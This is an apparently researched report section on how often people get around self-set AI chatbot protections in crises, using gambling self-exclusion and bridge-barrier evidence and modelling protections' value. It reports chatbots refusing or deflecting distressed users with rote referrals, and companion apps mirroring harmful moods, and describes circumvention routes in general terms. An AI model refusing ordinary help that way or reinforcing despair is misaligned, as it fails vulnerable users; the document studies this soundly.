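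*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why people choose a chatbot in a crisis. It draws on written testimonies from 53 US adults who had done so and interviews with 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. The study did not examine circumvention and mentions no safeguards other than those set by the chatbots' providers, but its findings help explain the appeal of chatbots that a protection has to overcome.

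A third of respondents (33%) feared that others would judge them. Almost as many (32%) had no access to a professional or a friend at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. About a quarter (26%) did not want to burden anyone. One person wrote that turning to ChatGPT took the least effort. Most of these reasons would still apply to someone who had named a supporter in advance, and the fear of being a burden might be stronger at two in the morning, when the supporter is asleep.

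Conflict with other people was also the most common trigger, in 40% of the testimonies. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. This is a problem for any protection that relies on a single supporter. If Ruth's bad night starts with an argument with her sister, she may not want to hear from her sister and may remove her from the settings more because of the argument than because she wants to be unprotected.

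Privacy is another reason to avoid a protection. Among the posts collected by Zhu and colleagues, some users asked whether embarrassing chats ever disappear and stayed anxious even after deleting their accounts. Eighteen of the teenagers' posts mention shame, often along with attempts to hide how much they used the app. A person with these worries might open a second account to keep a conversation out of their main history. If the new account has no alert, they also lose that protection, perhaps without thinking about it.

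There is less evidence about fear of escalation, the fear that telling a chatbot too much will bring in the police, an ambulance or a worried relative. Ajmani and colleagues do not report it among the three most common reasons. The closest evidence is still the survey of suicide hotline callers cited by Pendse and colleagues. Unlike hotlines, most chatbots have not been able to send emergency services, which may be part of their appeal. As companies add human review and alerts, chatbots will become more like hotlines in this respect, and more users may hold back as those callers did.

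### When a refusal fails someone

Some people get around a safeguard because it has refused them help. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have designed some chatbots to limit their legal liability. When a user seems to be in crisis, these chatbots refuse to continue or give a standard referral to a hotline. People who have no other support may end up worse off. A teenager describing their distress for the first time might take the referral as a rejection and be less willing to talk to anyone about it again.

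They would prefer chatbots to act more like community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who learn to notice warning signs and guide people towards care. The chatbot would ask directly about the person's level of risk and keep talking while it made a referral. It might help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. It would also make clear that trained people are more reliable than it is, and would recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objected.

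The testimonies give this argument some support. None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One became frustrated at being told to call a helpline and went to sleep. By contrast, 60% took some constructive step after the conversation, by using a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, seeking professional care or talking to someone they knew.

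However, the respondents had all chosen to use a chatbot, and more than half had never tried a helpline. Nearly 80% were satisfied with the conversation they described. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and it had no comparison group to show what respondents would have done without the chatbot. The testimonies are not independent support for the argument, because the two papers share several authors. Kaveladze and colleagues disclose that some of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes chatbots. They also suggest that governments might shield developers who follow agreed guidelines from liability, which could benefit Microsoft.

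The main objection is that a route to help can also lead to harm. Kaveladze and colleagues accept that refusals protect users from unreliable advice and deliberate misuse. A model that keeps responding has more chances to produce something dangerous, and there is no way to be sure what the person will do with an answer. The same person may want both help and harm. One clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people often think about suicide and about getting help at the same time.

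Sophie Rottenberg's case bears on both sides of this disagreement. ChatGPT talked with her for months, often kindly, and she still did not tell anyone else. But Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Sophie did not want to tell her therapist. That is close to what Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to do. Her case is a strong warning against sympathetic conversation that never leads to another person, but we can't tell from it whether a better-designed conversation would have led her to one.

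A safeguard can refuse dangerous information without ending the conversation, and this seems the better design for Ruth's topic restriction too. If the assistant declines to discuss the subject she barred but stays to help her through the night, she has less reason to reword her messages or open another app. The assistant would still have to recognise the subject when she raised it indirectly, and longer conversations would give it more opportunities to get this wrong.

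### Indirect wording that isn't evasion

People also speak indirectly when there is no protection to get around. One respondent in the study by Ajmani and colleagues wanted to know about her own possible symptoms, but asked how to tell whether a woman of 41 had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. She could have asked this ordinary health question in the first person without being refused. The researchers compare asking questions like hers to using a search engine. She may also have found it easier to ask about a stranger.

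In its account of the Raine case, OpenAI treats indirect questions as deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards. That may be right in some conversations, but a system that treated every question about a third person as such an attempt would misjudge people who are curious, embarrassed or worried about a friend. It might also teach them that asking for information is suspicious.

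## How often do people get around their own protections, and how can that be measured?

Nobody appears to have published a breach rate for self-set AI protections, meaning the share of people using one who get around it at least once in a stated period. Reddit posts can't supply this rate, but a provider could get closer. OpenAI tells people invited to be trusted contacts that it may process the status of their invitation, including whether it expired and whether the user later removed them. The company could therefore count how many users have an active contact and how many remove one, but it does not seem to have released either figure.

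Gambling is the closest field with data on how often this happens. Gamblers can ask to be barred from gambling for a set time, which is called self-exclusion. Sweden's national self-exclusion scheme, Spelpaus, launched in January 2019 and blocks people from nearly all gambling with companies licensed in the country. In studies of the scheme, 38% to 68% of people who had excluded themselves gambled anyway.

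### The Swedish studies

Two of the surveys used the same market-research company's panel. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) surveyed people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Its follow-up, *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023), included anyone who had gambled even once. Both surveys asked people who had used Spelpaus whether they had gambled during their exclusion and, if so, on what. The Swedish Gambling Authority (2023), which runs Spelpaus, asked much the same questions of people it reached through helplines, peer associations and local councils.

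Two more studies used records from a gambling clinic in southern Sweden, where staff had noted what patients told them. *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022) covers eight months of 2021. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* (Miles, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) includes records going back to 2019, so the two samples overlap.

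| Study | Self-excluders | What counted | Time covered | Gambled anyway | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | 65, out of 997 online gamblers | Any gambling during exclusion, by the person's own account | January 2019 to May 2020 | 38% | Online casino (13 of 25) |
| Håkansson and Komzia | 135, out of 1,505 gamblers | The same | January 2019 to May 2022 | 49% | Online casino (40 of 65) |
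| Swedish Gambling Authority | 607, current or past | The same | January 2019 to April 2023 | 41% | Online casino games and slots (71% of those who gambled) |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | 60 patients | Gambling during exclusion, as noted in clinical records | Patients seeking treatment January to September 2021 | 68% | Unlicensed websites (28 of 41) |
| Miles and colleagues | 114 patients | The same | New patients January 2019 to August 2021 | 59% to 67% | Unregistered websites (40 of 67) |

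Licensed casinos check the register at every login, so an excluded person who plays at an online casino has almost certainly used an unlicensed one or someone else's identity. Miles and colleagues found 14 patients who had used another person's ID. Most other cases are displacement to unlicensed casinos.

The rise from 38% to 49% between the panel surveys may not be real. Håkansson and Widinghoff's total included two people who would not answer, while Håkansson and Komzia left out two such people. If both surveys leave them out, the figures are 40% and 49%, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce the gap. The shift towards online casinos also appears smaller than reported. Håkansson and Komzia counted 40 people who used one among the 65 who breached, which is 62%, compared with 52% in 2020. They report 82%, but their published percentages seem to be calculated from 49 people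 instead of 65.

The Authority's subgroup figures have a similar problem. It reports that 53% of people with signs of problem gambling and 88% of those who mainly wanted to avoid adverts had gambled during exclusion. Given the sizes of those groups, the total would have to be at least 46%, not 41%.

### Why the figures differ

Clinic patients have the highest rate partly because people whose self-exclusion works have less reason to seek treatment. The panel surveys have the opposite bias, towards people who are well enough to answer questionnaires for shopping credits.

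The studies also count gambling that Spelpaus does not cover. For example, nine of the 25 people who gambled in the 2020 survey had bought lottery tickets in shops, which is circumvention only if they had meant to give up lotteries too. The Authority estimates that about 37% of its respondents had probably used unlicensed companies. This is a better measure of circumvention than its 41% figure, which includes lottery tickets and card games with friends.

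Measured breach rates for older self-exclusion schemes depend heavily on where researchers look. *A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* (Kotter, Kräplin and colleagues, 2018) gathered 19 studies of schemes at physical venues and found breach rates from 8% to 59% for gambling at the venues people had excluded themselves from. Håkansson and Widinghoff break the review's figures down further and give 12% to 75% for gambling elsewhere during a casino exclusion, which entry checks at that casino would miss.

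Another measure is how many people stop gambling altogether. Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, followed Swiss gamblers for a year, including some whom casinos had excluded without their requesting it. Only 12.1% of the excluded gamblers gave up gambling entirely. The other 87.9% did not necessarily breach their exclusion, because the Swiss system still allows them to play shop lotteries and local poker tournaments.

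The share of people who breach also depends on the length of the period measured. If a person has the same chance *q* of breaching in any month, the chance of at least one breach in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 3%, that comes to 3% after one month, 17% after six and 31% after twelve. The Swedish panel surveys each combine exclusions of one, three, six and twelve months into a single percentage. A literature review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, describes one study in which a fifth of self-excluders had tried to breach after six months, and another in which about a third had gambled at an excluded venue over periods of up to two years. Because the periods differ, the schemes may have worked equally well.

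Miles and colleagues could not tell from the records whether nine of their 114 self-excluders had gambled, so the share who broke their exclusion could be anywhere from 59%, if all nine kept to it, to 67%, if none did. The records also did not show whether another 73 patients had excluded themselves.

Later evidence shows that self-excluded people still gamble on unlicensed sites, but it does not provide a newer breach rate. The Swedish Gambling Authority's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) lists being on the self-exclusion register among the main reasons people give for playing outside the licence system. SBC News' *Sweden’s channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives* (2026) reports that the regulator still named self-excluded players as the main users of unlicensed sites in 2025. Both sources describe people who use unlicensed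 sites, but measuring a breach rate requires a sample of people who excluded themselves. Most self-excluded people could be keeping to their exclusion even if those who breach it made up most of the unlicensed sites' customers.

These percentages can't be used to forecast how often people will get around AI safeguards. Ruth's protections cover one account or one phone, while Spelpaus covers a whole licensed market, so it should be easier for her to go elsewhere. But she is tempted to undo her protections on a few bad nights a year, whereas someone with a gambling problem may be tempted every payday. The choice to self-exclude is also often less settled than hers. When the Authority asked 5,503 people at sign-up how long they had been considering it, 41% had decided within a day. The gambling research is still relevant to AI because it shows that people found other places to gamble even when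 a single national register covered them, and that researchers have to ask about those places to find out.

### Four rates from one set of people

An AI study would need to state the denominator of any rate it reports. Suppose 1,000 adults each keep a topic restriction like Ruth's for a year. Two hundred of them have at least one crisis, for a total of 500 crises. The person gets around the restriction in 150 of those crises, and 80 different people do this at least once.

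These users also try to disable their protections 100 times, 25 times while well, for lasting reasons, and 75 times during a crisis. In 45 of the crisis attempts, the person goes on to discuss the barred subject. In the other 30, the person reconsiders and doesn't discuss it. People also try other routes, sometimes several in one night, but to keep the sums simple, we assume that no crisis contains more than one circumvention.

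| Route tried in a crisis | Tries | Reached the barred subject | Rate for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the restriction off | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| Opening a new account | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Using another app or model | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Rephrasing the request | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The same year gives four kinds of rate:

- **Per person:** people who circumvent at least once, divided by everyone with the protection. This is the breach rate, and here it is 80 ÷ 1,000, or 8%.
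- **Per crisis:** crises that include a circumvention, divided by all crises. This is 150 ÷ 500, or 30%.
- **Per disabling attempt:** disabling attempts that lead to circumvention, divided by all disabling attempts. This is 45 ÷ 100, or 45%.
- **Per route:** successful tries by one route, divided by all tries by that route. This runs from 20% to 95%.

Suppose 1,000 people set a restriction, 200 of them have a crisis, and 80 of those 200 get around it. The company could truthfully announce that 92% of its users kept to their restriction, but that figure includes the 800 people who had no crisis to test it. Among the users who did have a crisis, 40% got around the restriction. If some of them had more than one crisis, a critic who counted crises instead of people could truthfully say that the restriction failed in nearly a third of the crises it was meant for.

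The rate per crisis is the most useful to Ruth, who wants to know what will happen on a bad night. It is also the hardest to calculate, because someone has to count the crises in which nobody got around a protection. A few people can also heavily affect the rate. If ten users account for 60 of the 150 circumventions, 30% overstates the risk for most of the others.

The rate per disabling attempt is easy to compute but also easy to misread. Its denominator includes the 25 sensible revisions, so the rate would fall if more people revised their settings when well, even if circumventions at night stayed the same. The rate also leaves out the 93 circumventions through new accounts and other apps, 62% of the total.

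Success rates for each route help a designer see where a protection fails, but the designer also needs the counts. Opening a new account works in a larger share of attempts than switching the restriction off, but it leads to fewer circumventions here because fewer people try it. Closing that route would not necessarily prevent all 36 circumventions, since some of those people would move to another app.

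Alerts to a supporter are even harder to study, because the system has nothing to record when someone keeps their distress to themselves. Researchers would have to learn of the crisis from another source and then check whether an alert was sent.

### What a provider's records contain

In the invented year, a provider that did not link accounts could find at most the 57 circumventions made by switching off the protection or rephrasing a request. If 35 people made them, the provider would calculate a breach rate of 3.5% from its logs instead of 8%. It could also overestimate the rate by counting revisions and harmless rewordings as circumvention.

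Account records are especially useful because few gamblers could accurately remember how much they spent or how long they played. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* compared poker players who excluded themselves with matched players who did not. The self-excluders' average spending over four weeks fell from €398.50 before the exclusion to €32.30 a year after it ended, and their playing time fell from 32.8 hours to 6.3. But account records can't show what players spent on sites outside the dataset.

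A provider could publish useful counts without reading any conversations. It would need to know how many people had each protection, how long they kept it, how many removed or weakened it, and how many restored it within, say, a week. It should leave out very small groups because readers might recognise someone in them. To detect second accounts, it would have to link them to the same person, and a user who wanted a private second account might reasonably refuse.

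It is less clear whether such research needs users' consent. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority let Håkansson and Åkesson use a public clinic's records without asking the patients, and one of the clinic's own therapists read them. An ethics committee would have reason to be stricter about chat logs, which can contain things a person has told nobody else, especially if the company paying for the study also sells the product. A fair rule would limit researchers to the settings history unless a user consents to having their conversations read.

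### Asking people

A survey can detect displacement, because people know which other apps they used. Researchers can also ask whether a change of settings was a revision or something the person regretted the next day. But the answers depend on memory and candour, and the people who were most unwell are the least likely to reply, since some may be in hospital or have died.

Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 people surveyed got around their restriction, and that 20 of those 80 never answer but everyone else does. The survey would then find a rate of 6.1% (60 of 980) instead of 8%, and the missing 20 may include the people who came to the most harm. Accounts from bereaved families, such as Sophie Rottenberg's, can show how a safeguard failed, but not how often this happens.

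Swedish gambling figures suggest how much survey results can differ from other evidence. According to SBC News, the regulator's survey of players put the licensed share of gambling at 89% in 2025, while its estimate from internet traffic put it at 78%. The methods don't measure quite the same thing, because the traffic method estimates turnover, which gives more weight to heavy gamblers. Even so, the survey implies an unlicensed share of 11%, half the 22% implied by the traffic estimate.

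Anonymity helps people to be candid and makes ethical approval easier. Because nobody could trace the answers in the 2020 Spelpaus survey to individuals, the Swedish Ethical Review Authority decided that the survey did not formally need approval. In a study of people in crisis, however, anonymity also means that researchers can't help somebody who reports being in danger. An ethics committee would probably want crisis contacts on every page, the freedom to skip questions, and a clear statement that nobody is reading the answers as they come in. Questions about how people get around their protections should also stay general, so that nobody learns a new method from the questionnaire.

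### Short surveys on the phone

Researchers can avoid some of the memory problem by sending a few questions to a person's phone every day or several times a week, a method called ecological momentary assessment. They might ask Ruth how low she feels, whether she has used any chatbot since the last message, and whether she got to something she had ruled out. This is probably the best way to measure a rate per crisis, because it would also record the bad nights when she left her settings alone.

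The Swiss study is a much slower version, with three questionnaires six months apart. Repeating the questions let the researchers track change. Among people who stayed excluded throughout, casino visits fell from 6.9 a month to 0.3. Because the survey covered each kind of gambling separately, it also showed that their play on international gambling sites fell only from 5.6 times a month to 3.0. But repeated surveys lose participants, and only 242 of the 346 people who started completed all three, even though the researchers paid them in shopping vouchers. Just 33 of those 242 had been excluded the whole time, well short of the 80 the researchers had calculated they would need. If the 12.1% who gave up gambling refers to that group, it amounts to four people.

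Missing responses are more troublesome in phone surveys, because participants may ignore the phone on the same nights they get around their protections. Counting a missed message as a night when the protection held would make the protection look more effective than it is. The questions may also change the behavior they measure, since asking Ruth every evening whether she has kept to her restriction also reminds her of it.

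Ethics reviewers would expect a plan for answers that suggest immediate danger, including who reads the answers, how quickly, and whom those readers may call. Participants would have to agree to the plan while they are well. Yet the better the plan, the more the study resembles an alert, and some participants may hold back for the same reasons they might with an alert.

### Donated chat histories

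Many chatbots let users download their past conversations, which participants could give to researchers. Unlike settings or questionnaires, these conversations show whether someone who reworded a refused message wanted to discuss the barred subject or just wanted company until morning. Researchers could also check the model's replies to distinguish restrictions the user got around from those the model failed to apply.

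People decide whether to donate their chats and which ones to hand over. A history from Ruth's main account would not include chats from a second account or another company's app, or anything she had deleted. She might well leave out the chats from her worst night, too. Donated chats are therefore better for finding out how people get round a protection than for estimating how many do.

The donated files also contain information about other people. Ruth can consent to a stranger reading about her illness, but her sister, who appears in the same file, has not agreed to this. Software on Ruth's own computer could remove names and irrelevant conversations before she sends anything, though a distinctive story can still identify a family. A committee would have to decide how long donors have to withdraw their files, and what researchers should do if they find a recent message that suggests danger.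 It would be kinder to invite people some weeks after a crisis than during one, even if the study loses some participants as a result.

### Randomised offers

The other methods can show how often people get around a protection, but not what those people would have done without it. To find that out, a provider could offer the protection to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who did not get the offer. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a similar randomised trial among online gamblers at risk of problems, which tested a seven-day self-exclusion that participants could not shorten.

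Suppose a fifth of the people offered a topic restriction accept it. Over the following year, 9% of everyone offered the restriction have a conversation in a crisis that they had wanted to avoid, compared with 10% of a group not offered it. The offer has lowered the figure by one percentage point. If it made no difference to people who turned it down, the whole effect comes from the fifth who accepted, and the reduction among them is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five percentage points. That assumption could be wrong, since reading the offer might lead someone who declines it to ring a friend.

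Researchers would have to measure the outcome outside the provider's app, for instance by surveying both groups by phone. Otherwise, a user who moved to another chatbot would count as a success. Researchers would also need to ask everyone at the start which conversations they wanted to avoid, because people without the protection have no recorded rule to compare with their behavior.

A trial is easier to justify ethically if it only adds protection. Nobody should lose a protection they already have or a safeguard that applies to every user, and anyone who asks for the new protection should get it, whichever group they are in. People still need to know they are in a study. An independent committee should be able to stop it early if, for example, more people in one group are coming to harm.

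The practical obstacle is the number of people a trial would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9% at the usual significance level, it would need about 13,500 people in each group. A trial could be smaller if it enrolled people who had already asked for a protection and randomised which of two versions they got. Detecting a drop in the breach rate from 8% to 6% would then take about 2,550 people per version. Few clinics could recruit that many, so outside researchers would almost certainly need an AI company to cooperate and to agree in advance to let them publish whatever they found.

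## What does a circumvention rate say about a protection's value?

A circumvention rate doesn't measure how much harm a protection prevents when it holds, or what happens to the people who get past it. A protection that often fails can therefore be worth more than one that rarely does.

### The value of a protection in one crisis

Suppose that Ruth's topic restriction averts an amount of harm, *b*, whenever it holds through a crisis. She circumvents it in a share *c* of her crises. Getting round it takes time and effort, and the delay may do her some good, so a share *d* of the benefit survives even then. But she may also end up somewhere worse than the assistant she started with, and *s* is the harm this adds. The value of the restriction per crisis is then:

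(1 − *c*)*b* + *c*(*db* − *s*)

The first part covers crises in which the restriction holds, and the second covers crises in which she gets around it. Any burden on ordinary days must be subtracted from the total.

This example uses invented values of 10 for *b*, 0.2 for *d* and 1 for *s*. For *c*, it uses 0.38, because 38% of self-excluders in Håkansson and Widinghoff's 2020 survey gambled anyway. That figure is only a stand-in, since it counts gamblers rather than crises. The restriction is then worth 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × (2 − 1), or 6.58, which is about two-thirds of the 10 it would be worth if Ruth never got around it.

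With these numbers, the restriction would have value even if she got around it every time, because the delay would avert 2 units of harm and the move elsewhere would add 1. If *c* stays at 38%, the value falls to zero only when *s* reaches about 18.3, which means each circumvention would have to add nearly twice as much harm as the restriction averts when it holds. That is possible, for instance if she leaves a cautious assistant for one that encourages her to act on her despair.

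The table compares this restriction with three others. All four would avert 10 if they held.

| Restriction | Circumvention rate (*c*) | Benefit that survives (*d*) | Added harm (*s*) | Value per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 38% | 20% | 1 | 6.58 |
| Same rate, much worse alternatives | 38% | 20% | 20 | −0.64 |
| Slow to get round, harmless alternatives | 60% | 50% | 0 | 7.00 |
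| Hard to get round, harmful alternatives | 20% | 0% | 10 | 6.00 |

The first two restrictions have the same circumvention rate, but one helps and the other does slightly more harm than good. People get around the third restriction three times as often as the fourth, but the third is still worth more.

The benefit *b* can be negative if the restriction blocks Ruth's request for comfort and she gives up. A designer who looked only at the circumvention rate would count that night as a success.

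The burden on ordinary days matters most for people who are rarely in crisis. Suppose Ruth loses 0.02 a day to the irritation and blocked conversations the restriction causes, or about 7.3 a year. If she has three crises a year, the restriction's benefit during crises is 19.7 a year, and she should keep it. If she has one crisis every two years, the benefit is only 3.3 a year, and she would do better without it, even though the circumvention rate is 38% in both cases.

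### When the worst nights are the ones that get through

The calculation so far weights every crisis equally. If people get around their protections mainly when they are in the most danger, the rate will make a protection look far better than it is.

Take 100 crises, 20 of which carry 80% of the expected harm, and suppose that people get round the protection in exactly those 20. The circumvention rate is 20%, but the protection has lost 80% of the benefit it could have had. If the avertable harm averages 10 per crisis, the rate suggests that the protection averts 8 on average, when it really averts 2. (This leaves out *d* and *s*.)

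Ruth, for example, might accept a refusal and go to bed on a mildly bad evening but try every route she knows on her worst night. But someone in deep despair may also be too exhausted to open a new account, and many circumventions may come from people who are merely bored or lonely. In that case, the plain rate would make the protection look worse than it is.

A risk-weighted circumvention rate takes account of this. It divides the expected harm in the crises where people got round the protection by the expected harm in all crises, which gives 80% in the example. If *w* is the risk-weighted rate and *b* is now the average avertable harm, the value per crisis becomes:

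*b*(1 − *w*(1 − *d*)) − *cs*

With *d* at 0.2 and *s* at 1, the protection in the example is worth 3.4 per crisis. Using the plain 20% for both rates would have given 8.2.

The risk-weighted rate is hard to calculate because somebody has to judge how dangerous each crisis was, preferably before knowing how it ended. It also depends on very few crises. If the protection had held in five of the 20 worst crises, the risk-weighted rate would have dropped from 80% to 60%, while the plain rate would have dropped only from 20% to 15%.

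Gambling research gives the worry some support. In the 2022 Swedish survey by Håkansson and Komzia, 89% of those who breached their self-exclusion had moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with 69% of those who kept to it. This means about 55% of self-excluders with moderate-risk or problem gambling breached, compared with about 25% of the others. People who breached were also more likely to have mental health problems.

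Yet weighting by risk raises the overall rate only modestly. Even if people with gambling problems suffered all of the harm, the rate would rise from 49% to about 55%, far less than the jump from 20% to 80% in the invented example. The survey's categories are broad, though, and could hide a small number of people in real danger. It also measured breaches and gambling problems at the same time, so some people's problems may have worsened because they breached.

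The same uncertainty affects any comparison between people who keep to a protection and people who don't. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which problem gambling symptoms eased after six months of self-exclusion, but less so among the fifth of people who had tried to breach it. The breaches may have undone some of the benefit, or those people may have had worse problems to begin with.

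*Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* gives an example of the second explanation from research on women taking a placebo. Those who took less than 80% of their pills died at 1.56 times the rate of those who took more. The pills contained no drug, so the women who skipped them must have differed in other ways. If Ruth does worse in the months when she gets round her restriction, that alone would not prove that keeping to it would have helped.

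### Swiss gamblers who found other places to play

The Swiss survey by Lischer and colleagues measured people's gambling problems as well as where they gambled. It followed the 33 people who stayed excluded all year, 76 who were excluded for only part of it, and 133 casino customers who were never excluded. Everyone answered a standard questionnaire about gambling problems, scored from 0 to 20, on which 5 or more indicates a probable gambling disorder.

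Among the 33 people who stayed excluded, the average score fell from 4.97 to 2.79 over the year. It fell from 2.59 to 2.25 in the group with shorter exclusions and barely changed among customers who were never excluded (1.26 to 1.27). The number of the 33 who spent at least 1,000 Swiss francs a month on gambling fell from 19 to 9, but seven people left that question blank at the end of the year, compared with two at the start.

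These improvements happened even though many people got round the exclusion. In the first questionnaire, which asked about the previous six months, 18 of the 33 people (55%) reported using unlicensed gambling sites. In the last, ten (30%) did. There is no sign here that people moved to unlicensed sites in large numbers once the casinos were closed to them, so the 30% alone doesn't show that the scheme failed.

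The control group is weak, however. Casino staff recruited it by handing out flyers, and nearly half of its members had no gambling problems at the start, compared with 8% of the excluded gamblers, so the group had less room to improve. People also tend to exclude themselves when their problems are at their worst, and some would have recovered anyway. Use of foreign gambling sites fell among the never-excluded customers too, so exclusion may not have caused the drop.

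*Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* gives a better idea of how much this matters because it matched its comparison players to the self-excluders. Among the heaviest players, those who did not exclude themselves also cut back over time, and self-exclusion seemed to reduce time spent playing but not money spent. The Swiss exclusions therefore probably helped less than the fall in scores suggests. Estimating *d* would also require knowing whether the ten people who used unlicensed sites got better, which the published results do not show.

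### Barriers at bridges

Suicide prevention has a longer record of what happens when one option is blocked. In the 1970s, a researcher traced 515 people whom others had held back at an American bridge between 1937 and 1971, along with 184 people whom a hospital had treated after other suicide attempts. The great majority of the 515 did not go on to take their own lives. The study was designed to test a common objection to bridge barriers, that anyone stopped there would just go somewhere else, and this result is evidence against it. But it doesn't show that a barrier alone would have the same effect, because another person had stepped in to help each of the 515.

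The verdict on a suicide barrier at a Toronto bridge reversed between four and eleven years after it was built, though its circumvention rate stayed close to zero. When Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues first studied it, after four years, nobody had got past it, but a rise in deaths at other bridges had cancelled out the gain. Their 2017 paper, *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, compared the eleven years before the barrier with the eleven years after it. Adjusted for population, deaths at the bridge fell from 9.0 a year to 0.1, and only one person got past the barrier. The rise at other bridges had faded, and deaths there averaged 10.0 a year, close to the 9.6 before the barrier.

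Sinyor and colleagues suspect that press coverage of the bridge contributed to the early rise. They also warn that they could not control for other changes in the city. Toronto's total suicides fell from about 248 a year to 212, a much larger drop than one barrier could explain, so those other changes may also have reduced deaths at other bridges. Even so, a researcher who stopped after four years would have concluded that displacement had cancelled the benefit.

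Some barriers save lives even though people can still get past them. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide*, studied four bridges with incomplete barriers. Deaths fell by 63% at one and 74% at another. The other two showed no clear change, though one had so few deaths that the study could have missed a real effect. Knowing that a barrier had gaps was therefore not enough to predict whether it would save lives.

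Limits on medicine sales are closer to Ruth's settings, since they slow people down without making anything unavailable. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 systematic reviews. After the UK limited how much of one common medicine a shop could sell at a time, hospital admissions for poisoning with it fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. The evidence on deaths was mixed. These findings are about the best support there is for thinking that *d* can be above zero, although the studies followed people for only a year or two.

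The evidence on substitution is not clear-cut. Steeg and colleagues include one review that found an 86% fall in deaths at protected sites and a 44% rise at nearby sites, with the fall outweighing the rise. Another, by the English health advisory body NICE, reported no significant increase elsewhere. But NICE's best estimate was a 46% rise, close to the first review's figure, with a range from a 16% fall to a 154% rise. The data were too thin to show whether deaths elsewhere had increased.

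Later evidence is more encouraging. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pooled the studies again and found that deaths at nearby sites changed by only 1%, with a range from 15% lower to 20% higher. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* estimates that after a barrier went up on a bridge in Victoria, Australia, jumping suicides at all locations in the state were 65% lower than expected. That figure depends heavily on how many deaths the researchers expected, because jumping suicides fell only from 4.6% to 3.6% of all suicides.

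People may also turn to another means. When 13 countries made one widely used means less dangerous, deaths by other means rose in eight, fell in two and stayed level in three. The reviews are also not fully independent, because many cover the same few bridges. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

Most of the benefit of these barriers seems to come from people who do not look for an alternative, perhaps because the crisis passes before they reach one. Ruth's alternatives are much closer than another bridge, which may be miles away. She can open another chatbot on the same phone, or get information from a search engine or a book. So for her topic restriction, *c* is probably higher than at a bridge, and *d* is probably lower.

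Ruth's other protections may be more like the bridge example. People in suicidal crises often say they prefer a particular means, much as some users are attached to one companion character. If Ruth's phone blocks her companion app, she may give up for the night. If she wrote from a second account to avoid the alert to her sister, she would lose nearly all of the alert's benefit, but she wouldn't necessarily be exposed to anything worse if that account runs on the same model.

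### Where people end up

The size of *s* depends on which system the person moves to, and those systems differ greatly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines 960 conversations in which a language model played one of six people in a suicidal crisis. A second language model counted harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, playing down the danger or replacing human contact.

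The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances per conversation and the general assistants 5.0, but the general assistants varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. So *s* might be close to zero if Ruth switched between the two most careful assistants, but it could be large if she went to Grok or a companion app.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) suggests one reason companions do badly. In 1,674 test dialogues with Replika, the app tended to support the user or mirror their mood, which could reinforce harmful behaviour in high-risk conversations. A companion that agrees with Ruth may feel kinder to her than an assistant that has just refused her.

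These counts cannot go straight into the formula, because nobody knows how much harm one bad reply does. Both studies simulated their users. Liao and colleagues asked six experts to check their definitions of harmful behaviour, but used a language model to apply them. One of the three Character.AI characters they tested was designed to be a bully. Companies also update these products often, so the ranking may not last. Above all, the tests show what might happen to someone who moves, but they don't measure how many people with a self-set protection move or where they go.

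An average can also hide the people who fare worst. Suppose nine in ten circumventions lead somewhere just as careful as the original assistant, and one in ten leads somewhere that adds 15 units of harm. The average *s* is 1.5, and the first example would still be worth 6.39 per crisis. But a person in the harmful tenth saves 2 through the delay and loses 15, which leaves them 13 units worse off than if they had never set the restriction. A provider that published only the average would have no reason to look for these people.

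### False reassurance

A protection can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Ruth might skip an appointment because she trusts her settings to keep her safe. False reassurance is probably a greater risk for her sister, who cannot see how the settings are working and knows only that she has received no alert.

Suppose that without any alert, Ruth's sister notices 30 of every 100 crises because the two of them talk on the phone. Ruth then adds an alert that reaches her sister in 40 of the 100. If her sister keeps ringing as before and notices 30% of the other 60, she learns of 58 crises in total. If she rings less because of the alert and notices only 10% of the other 60, she learns of 46. The alert still helps in that case, but less than if she had kept ringing as before.

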